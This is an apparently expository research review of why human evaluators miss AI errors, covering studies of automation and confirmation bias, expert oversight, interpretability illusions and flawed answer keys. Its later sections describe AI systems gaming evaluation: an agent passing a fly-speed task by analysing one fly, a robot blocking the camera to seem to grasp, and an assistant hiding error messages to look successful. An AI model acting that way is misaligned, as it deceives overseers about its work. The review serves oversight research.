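All four explanations probably account for some ratings. Bias and real liking are the hardest to separate, because both lead people to choose the same answer. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that vary the presentation and ask a question with a right answer. If a longer explanation alone makes people more confident that an answer is correct, their taste in prose doesn't justify the added confidence.

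By this standard, there is good evidence that length and confident wording bias ratings. The evidence for layout is weaker, because studies of bold text and lists mostly recorded which answer people preferred, and preferring a readable answer isn't a mistake. Researchers could put the same false claim about a tenant's deposit in a plain paragraph and in a tidy list with bold headings, then ask evaluators whether the claim is true. If more evaluators believed the claim when it appeared in the list, the layout would be misleading them.

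## Does checking an AI's answer correct a mistaken belief about it?

The crowdworkers who missed factual errors in assertive answers had under three minutes to check each pair. With more time and a search engine, people might find such errors and change their minds, but confirmation bias and automation bias could stop them. Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little attention to contrary evidence. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

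Either bias can lead an evaluator to approve a wrong answer, but the two require different remedies. Hiding that an answer came from an AI might prevent automation bias, though it would not help someone who defends whichever answer they saw first.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people far more time to check answers than most labelling jobs allow. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants had no experience of these subjects. Experts verified the correct answers, and the researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them online by pasting in the text.

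Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its step-by-step argument, and revised their estimate. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

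In this test setting, called open consultancy, the evaluator sees the answer the AI chose and its argument for it, and must judge whether the answer is right. In many earlier experiments, researchers told the AI which answer to defend and assigned it the wrong one half the time, so participants gained nothing by deferring to the AI. Open consultancy is closer to real evaluation work, where deferring to the AI is often a good strategy.

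About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream", and its guidance suggested looking up both words.

The guidance did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A participant who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, also reports on ten people who never saw the AI's answers and relied on web searches alone. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%.

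Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but the AI probably led participants to the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and so made their scores more alike. A majority vote would not correct these shared errors.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

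Participants' notes suggest how this happened. One person who had followed the guidance found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another researched each of GPT-4's questions to see whether the results agreed with its answer, and they did. But the questions came from the same model that had made the mistake. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

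### Does the rise in confidence show bias?

An evaluator can have good reason to become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who finds no contradiction should conclude

P(right, after finding none) = (0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 80%

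When the answer is wrong, this evaluator has a 70% chance of finding no error and justifiably becoming more confident in it. So a single case in which an evaluator becomes more confident in a wrong answer doesn't prove bias.

The average over all wrong answers is more revealing. In the other 30% of cases the evaluator finds a contradiction, and confidence should drop from 75% to 33%. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0 and 75% is about 1.10. Finding nothing adds 0.31 and finding a contradiction subtracts 1.79, so the average change for wrong answers is

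0.70 × 0.31 − 0.30 × 1.79 ≈ −0.32

The average can never rise if the evaluator is well calibrated, which here means starting from the right prior and knowing how often a search gives each result for right and for wrong answers. Writing e for a search result, the average change for wrong answers is

Σ P(e | wrong) × ln[P(e | right) / P(e | wrong)]

The average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The ratio in brackets averages at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the average change is zero if the search is uninformative and negative otherwise.

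Recchia and colleagues do not make this argument, but it supports their conclusion. If confidence rises on average across wrong answers, people are probably misreading what they find. They may be favouring the AI's side, or they may just overestimate how good they are at finding errors. The table compares two evaluators who run the same searches, which find a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers. One evaluator knows this rate, and the other believes it is 90%.

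| | Knows that searches expose 30% of errors | Believes that searches expose 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after finding no contradiction | 80% | 97% |
| Confidence after finding a contradiction | 33% | 14% |
| Average change in log-odds, wrong answers | −0.32 | +0.71 |
| Average change in log-odds, right answers | +0.20 | +1.99 |

The second evaluator reads each result without favouring either side, but holds a wrong structural assumption: "If this answer were wrong, I would have found out." This assumption is enough to raise confidence in wrong answers. It also fits another of the experiment's results. Between participants' first and last estimates, the odds they gave to the AI's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong. So participants did learn something real from checking, but many of them seem to have treated an unsuccessful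 search as strong evidence that the AI was right.

Some participants may also have been slow to use what they already knew. One could not settle a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was right more often than not, a reason that was available before the search began. If people set aside their trust in the AI at first and rely on it only when research fails, their confidence rises even though they have not misread any evidence.

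The biggest limitation is that only twelve of the AI's answers were wrong. All the participants saw the same twelve, so recruiting more people would not have made the set more representative. Suppose that, in the example above, a search exposes each error either for everybody or for nobody. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator would then become more confident on average in about 8.5% of random sets of twelve wrong answers. The web might also be misleading on some of the twelve questions. GPT-4 learned from a great deal of web text, so a web search is not a fully independent check on it.

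A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by asking participants, before they search, how likely they are to find an error if there is one. It could also have a second group research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. If that group became just as confident in the twelve wrong answers, the cause would be the online evidence rather than a wish to confirm the AI's answers.

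An AI's answer may influence evaluators before they see it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator can guess what the model will claim, and may already be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things.

### Gains that do not come from checking

An earlier experiment had made supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors look easier. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer 100 questions on each of two tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. One used exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes allowed per question, too little time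 to read the story. On both tasks, people who used the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and they also did better than they had without help.

The results for each task come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for doing better than the model without help, because the experiment needed people who would do worse than the model on their own. The researchers thought participants had succeeded partly by questioning the model closely and checking whether its replies were consistent.

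Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit this account well. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all.

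Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This simple strategy can produce large gains. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, which gives a score of 55%. An AI gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those the person doesn't. If the person answers what they know and copies the AI on everything else, the pair will score

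0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%

The pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the AI's accuracy improves to 95%, the pair will score 97%, but the person will approve every mistake the AI makes on questions the person can't answer, which is where oversight is most needed.

The transcripts do not prove that participants used this strategy, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The strategy also can't explain the gains on QuALITY, where participants couldn't already know the answers because they hadn't read the story. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy on QuALITY.

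In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly on their own. After chatting with GPT-3.5, 192 people scored 71%, below the model's 75%. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers did somewhat better than those who did not.

Some participants in this experiment did catch the model's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants received one question that the model had previously answered wrongly, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. People can therefore check a model's answer by questioning it, although this works less well if the model's errors are consistent.

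### Assistance from newer models

Research with newer models also suggests that AI assistance does not reliably help people catch mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. The panels and the AI made different mistakes. Human oversight can improve on the AI's judgement where the panels were right and the AI was wrong, which happened on 12.7% of all items.

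Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, a Claude Sonnet model proposed up to three answers with short reasons. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Assistance | Panel accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | Panel accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three proposed answers | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points | fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
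| Question split into parts | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points | rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed little with the assistance, but people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and corrected far fewer of its mistakes. With the first kind of assistance, the share of unsafe plans that panels judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on one dataset. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the assistance may not have caused all of the change.

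People had trouble picking the correct answer even when it was on the screen. On a dataset about deception, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its proposed answers was right, people who chose one of the proposed answers picked the right one only 11% of the time. Guessing would have found it at least a third of the time. The model's top-ranked answer probably looked best to people too, since they couldn't have been deferring to the ranking, which the researchers had hidden by shuffling the answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people also missed errors when the information meant to help them check an answer included a recommended decision.

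### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

These experiments do not show whether people trust a suggestion more when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this by asking 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a suggested grade for one student's exercise. Each teacher was told, at random, either that a colleague had suggested the grade or that an algorithm had. The exercise had five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and the suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the grade should have been 8, while others saw only one, so it should have been 2.

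The teachers then gave their own grade. The table shows how far that grade was from the fair one on average, and the difference between the labels after adjusting for teachers' characteristics.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
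| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, the algorithm label made the average error 22% larger. This is good evidence of automation bias, because only the label differed. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but that estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In an analysis of all the teachers together, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

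The teachers' errors were large whichever label they saw. Accepting the suggested grade would have been an error of 3 points, and teachers were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average when they saw the colleague label. The marked answers showed the fair grade, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the errors. Teachers may have moved their grades towards the suggested one regardless of its source. Some may have disagreed that one correct answer in five deserves only 2 out of 10. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because every group saw a suggested grade.

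It is unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. But they report that teachers rated the algorithm less able than the human colleague, including when the grade was too harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a grade they had already chosen. The same team has registered another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

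The extra deference to harsh algorithmic grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but the results give no sign that familiarity with technology protected teachers from the error.

### What makes people correct a suggestion?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes to the review process affect how many mistakes people catch. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures. On each screen, workers saw a table from a company report and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

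Every participant checked ten figures. Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things: whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. They measured performance on the last seven figures, of which four were wrong.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest it may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best. Recchia and colleagues' participants also became more confident in wrong answers despite much larger rewards, so lack of effort is probably not the main problem in either study.

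People who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later mistakes either. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Participants in this experiment may have judged each figure separately, or held beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Those who missed the early errors would also have had no reason to become more careful.

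Having to enter the correct figure made people less likely to reject the suggested one. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. This can still be a problem in jobs such as safety auditing, where an auditor would usually rather investigate a false alarm than miss a dangerous output. For such work, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects.

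Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Of the participants, 1,230 had completed a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

These results do not show that sceptics are better evaluators in general, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject them. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong figures and 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 15%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate, at 72% against 71%. If only 5% are wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate, at 84% against 75%, although the sceptic still catches more of the mistakes. Attitude was also the only factor the researchers could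 not assign at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

The kind of mistake made the largest difference to whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. There was no comparison group without AI suggestions, so automation bias may not explain the low rate. People who misunderstand a rule could easily make the same mistake without AI, and they would not discover their misunderstanding by looking at the table again.

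## Are experts and auditors protected from these errors?

Experts can also misjudge AI outputs, because a habit that usually works can keep them from noticing a case where it doesn't. Hiring them could still help, since an accountant who knew the rules on greenhouse gas figures would presumably have caught more of the errors that most of the online workers missed.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

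Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. All soon saw a "smothered mate", a well-known sequence that here took five moves. The position also contained a less familiar win in three. Players who missed it then saw the position again with one piece moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win. Twelve other experts, who knew both solutions, guessed how many players would find the shorter one.

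| Players | Experts' guess | Found the shorter win at first | Found it once the smothered mate was ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 86% | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% | 100% |

The players had the knowledge they needed, because they all found the shorter win when the familiar smothered mate wasn't available. When it was available, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating them in a game. The experts who made the guesses badly underestimated the effect, and one said that "No Master would miss" the shorter solution.

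*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) describes a follow-up by the same researchers. "Einstellung" is the German word psychologists use for this kind of fixation. The researchers tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. After finding the smothered mate, these players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. An auditor who reports having considered other explanations may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

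The strongest players, the Grandmasters, all found the shorter win. However, the groups were small (18% of the Masters means two out of eleven), and players typically spent only about ten seconds looking for a shorter win, though they had unlimited time. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Experts therefore seem most at risk when their usual method gives an acceptable result, because they have no reason to look further. Auditors of AI systems could often be in that position, though these experiments tested only chess players.

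### Missing what one is not looking for

Experts can also overlook something in plain view. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it, and that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task.

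Radiologists can also miss medically important findings, whereas ignoring a gorilla might be harmless. Hults and colleagues also describe a study in which 50 radiologists were looking for nodules and the final scan showed a large breast mass. Two-thirds did not report it, and those with more years of experience did no better.

*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, compared with 56% of experts. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices, but the 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could be somewhat worse than novices at noticing it, or much better.

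Individual studies conflict on whether experts notice unexpected objects more often than novices. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), by contrast, found that fingerprint examiners were less likely than novices to notice a gorilla that covered nearly the whole print, although they were better at matching prints. Ekelund and colleagues found that an object's relevance to the experts' field made no notable difference, which counts against the idea that experts notice surprises that matter in their work and filter out the rest.

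What experts are told to look for may matter more than their experience. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Likewise, an auditor told to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests could overlook an invented citation in one of its answers.

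### Experts do find errors in their own field

Expertise still helps. The radiologists found more nodules than the untrained participants, and *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes research in which chess experts, even in their first five glances, looked more at the pieces that mattered for the best move.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions in their fields. All ten identified incorrect answers before the researchers gave them a list of error types, and the list did not help them find notably more. These results don't show how many errors they missed. Several experts worried that plausible false statements would mislead non-experts.

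In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. Given one wrong rating and one correct rating, an expert would agree less with the wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But experts detected only 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points off, and 55% when it was four points off. After seeing the AI's ratings, they changed only 17% of their own when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Keeping their own ratings protected them from most of the planted errors, but also meant they seldom used the AI's correct ratings.

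Experts also need time to use what they know. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Knowing a subject is different from knowing how AI systems behave. For instance, people with technical backgrounds were no better than others at identifying which sentences in a model's reasoning text had influenced later ones. But using AI often can help with some judgements. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of AI-generated articles and 53% of human-written ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing. Five people who often wrote with language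 models were highly accurate at the same task.

The less experienced annotators assumed that people write more grammatically than AI, and they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew that people make more grammatical mistakes, and they recognised the particular words that AI overuses. The study can't prove that experience made the difference, because it included only nine people, who chose for themselves how much to use AI. But it is plausible, because people who write with ChatGPT know which text came from it and can learn what that text looks like.

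### Experience without a comparison

Software developers get less useful feedback when they judge how much time AI saves them, because they see how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

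The developers' estimate implies that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 80 with it, while the measured effect implies 119. Doing the tasks had barely changed their estimate. They may have better remembered how quickly the code appeared than how long they spent waiting for and correcting it. That would be a salience bias, but comparing their estimate with the measured times doesn't establish the cause. The trial is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because the developers were judging their own speed rather than the quality of an AI's output.

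The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published early results from a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but regards these estimates as unreliable and likely too low.

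The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Lower pay than in the first trial probably contributed.

Holding back tasks from the experiment can hide some of AI's benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for a quarter of tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 12.5%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the remaining tasks is only about 7%. The developers' expectations therefore affected what evidence the researchers could collect. Outside the experiment, developers who always use AI because they expect it to help also have no comparison that could show they are wrong.

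Developers may be better at telling where AI helps than at judging how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead, their median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The researchers looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

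METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers weakly favour the explanation that staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and adjusted for it. They acknowledge that staff may instead have adjusted too far, or may do work that AI helps with less.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the total gain from AI.

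When developers judge how much faster AI makes them, they may also overlook the work it creates for other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that colleagues then took longer to review the code and sent a larger share of it back for revision.

### How an inspection tool can mislead an auditor

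Auditors have tools that ordinary users lack, including ways to look inside a model. But they still have to interpret the evidence these tools produce, and they can misread it, as an early example from the language model BERT shows.

A neuron is a unit in a language model that produces one of the model's activations. To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the same neuron could appear to represent one simple concept when they searched one collection of text and a different concept when they searched another.

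Suppose a neuron activates fully whenever a sentence mentions a date or describes a quarrel. In an encyclopedia, 20% of sentences mention a date and 0.1% describe a quarrel. If an auditor draws ten of the sentences that activate the neuron, there is about a 96% chance that all ten will mention a date and the auditor will call it a date neuron. A second auditor, who searches a collection of novels, sees mostly quarrels and concludes that the neuron detects conflict. Reading more sentences from the same collection would make each auditor more confident.

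Both auditors assume that a neuron stands for one concept, and each dataset is too narrow to expose the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave this narrowness as one cause of this illusion, along with how BERT arranges sentences internally. They recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets.

Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's mixed activations into a larger set of features with clearer meanings. These can also mislead researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied them to untrained networks, whose weights were random numbers. On an automated test of interpretability, the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models.

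One possible reason is that text has its own patterns, such as recurring words, and a random network passes some of them on. Features of trained models can still be meaningful, but the result means that a clear label isn't enough evidence. An auditor also has to show that the model learned the feature and uses it, for example by changing the feature and checking whether the model's answers change as predicted.

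### When the answer key is wrong

Evaluators who grade with an answer key still assume that whoever wrote it was right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the experts who contributed them. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several of these answers wrong, but when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

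The better a model is, the more likely it is that an answer marked wrong points to a mistake in the key. Suppose that 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, that the model's errors are independent of the key's, and that two wrong answers never match. The chance that the model is actually right when the key marks it wrong is

P(model right | marked wrong) = P(key wrong) × P(model right) / P(answers differ)

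For a model that is right 50% of the time, the share of apparent mistakes that are actually correct answers is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 6%. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the share is 0.0588 / 0.0788, or about 75%, and the model would score only 92% on this key. An auditor who learned to trust answer keys when testing weak models would be wrong about most of the strong model's apparent mistakes.

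Checking only the answers marked wrong misses mistakes that the model shares with the expert, because the model's answer then matches the key and is marked right. Shared mistakes are quite possible when a model has learned from the same literature as the expert. A blind review of all the solutions, in which the reviewers didn't know which came from the key, would be fairer but would take much more of the experts' time.

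The wording of a question can contain hidden assumptions too. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the grading to accept the alternative answers they had seen.

### A correct result from the wrong method

Even when the answer key is right, a matching answer doesn't show that the system did the task properly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

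One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. It produced a tidy file with values close enough to the correct ones to pass, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group average.

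The scientists had a correct answer to compare with, but they also had to assume that an agent could reach it only by doing the analysis. The easier it is to pass with a shortcut, the less safe that assumption is. Suppose the flies' results follow a bell curve and the test accepts anything within half a standard deviation of the group average. An agent that reported the result of one randomly chosen fly would then pass about 38% of the time. If it had to pass on three separate groups of flies, the same shortcut would succeed only about 6% of the time.

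Expert knowledge helped the scientists with another task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had already gone wrong.

That check can't catch every mistake. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so an auditor would have to suspect this particular mistake to find it.

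Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words. An auditor has to choose which parts of such a log to read, and will probably choose the parts where they expect mistakes.

The laboratory team also disagreed about how much of the scientific method to include in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that a pass would partly reflect the scientists' own work. Sparse instructions made the agent's assumptions easier to see but led to slightly worse results in one small experiment. Passi and Singh studied a few cases closely and did not measure how often auditors miss such problems, but their examples show that scientists who know their field well can approve a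 faulty analysis when they check only its result.

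## What does training do with labels that rest on false beliefs?

When developers train a system on a mistaken label, the system learns to produce whatever the evaluator mistook for good work. If the developers knew what the evaluator believed, they might still be able to work out what the evaluator wanted.

### Rewarding what the evaluator thinks happened

Lang and Forré break a label down into three parts. A behaviour has certain true features. The evaluator sees some record of the behaviour and comes to believe that certain features are present, which may not be the true ones. The evaluator also attaches a value to each feature. Their feedback adds up the values of the features they believe are present, while the behaviour's true worth adds up the values of the features it really has:

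feedback = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

The values are the same in both formulas, so an evaluator can want exactly the right thing and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Suppose just two features matter for the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball. "Grasped" is worth 10 and "only in front" is worth 0.

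| Video | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Feedback | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasped | Grasped | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Only in front | Grasped | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator knows what happened, so it assigns a reward of 10 both to a real grasp and to blocking the camera's view. Training then doesn't favour the real grasp, and if blocking the view is easier, the robot will probably learn to do that.

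### Hiding errors and showing off

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, examines what ordinary training favours when evaluators see only part of what a system does. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, just as it would if the assistant had never tried.

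To see when training favours hiding the errors, suppose that a successful installation is worth 6 and not trying is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't find out about it. An evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it didn't try. The silent log therefore gets a rating of −5p, and training favours hiding errors whenever

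−5p > −4, which means p < 0.8

Even an evaluator who is 70% sure that a silent log conceals a failure scores it −3.5, which is better than the −4 for an honest error message. If half of all installations succeed, attempting one openly is worth 1 on average, and attempting one with errors hidden is worth 0.5. But to this evaluator, hiding errors appears to be worth 1.25.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows it if evaluators overestimate its behaviour more than they would overestimate the best possible behaviour, and therefore rate it higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. When Lang and colleagues simulated the installation example, the assistant switched between hiding errors and reporting them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

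More suspicion can also make the assistant's behaviour worse. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, but the assistant can turn on a long, detailed log that the user would rather not see. If the evaluator thinks that no output usually means the assistant skipped the job, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the system does something worse to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

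They also prove that at least one of these two problems must occur whenever ordinary training replaces the truly best behaviour with a worse one that looks better. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.) The reasoning is short. For any behaviour,

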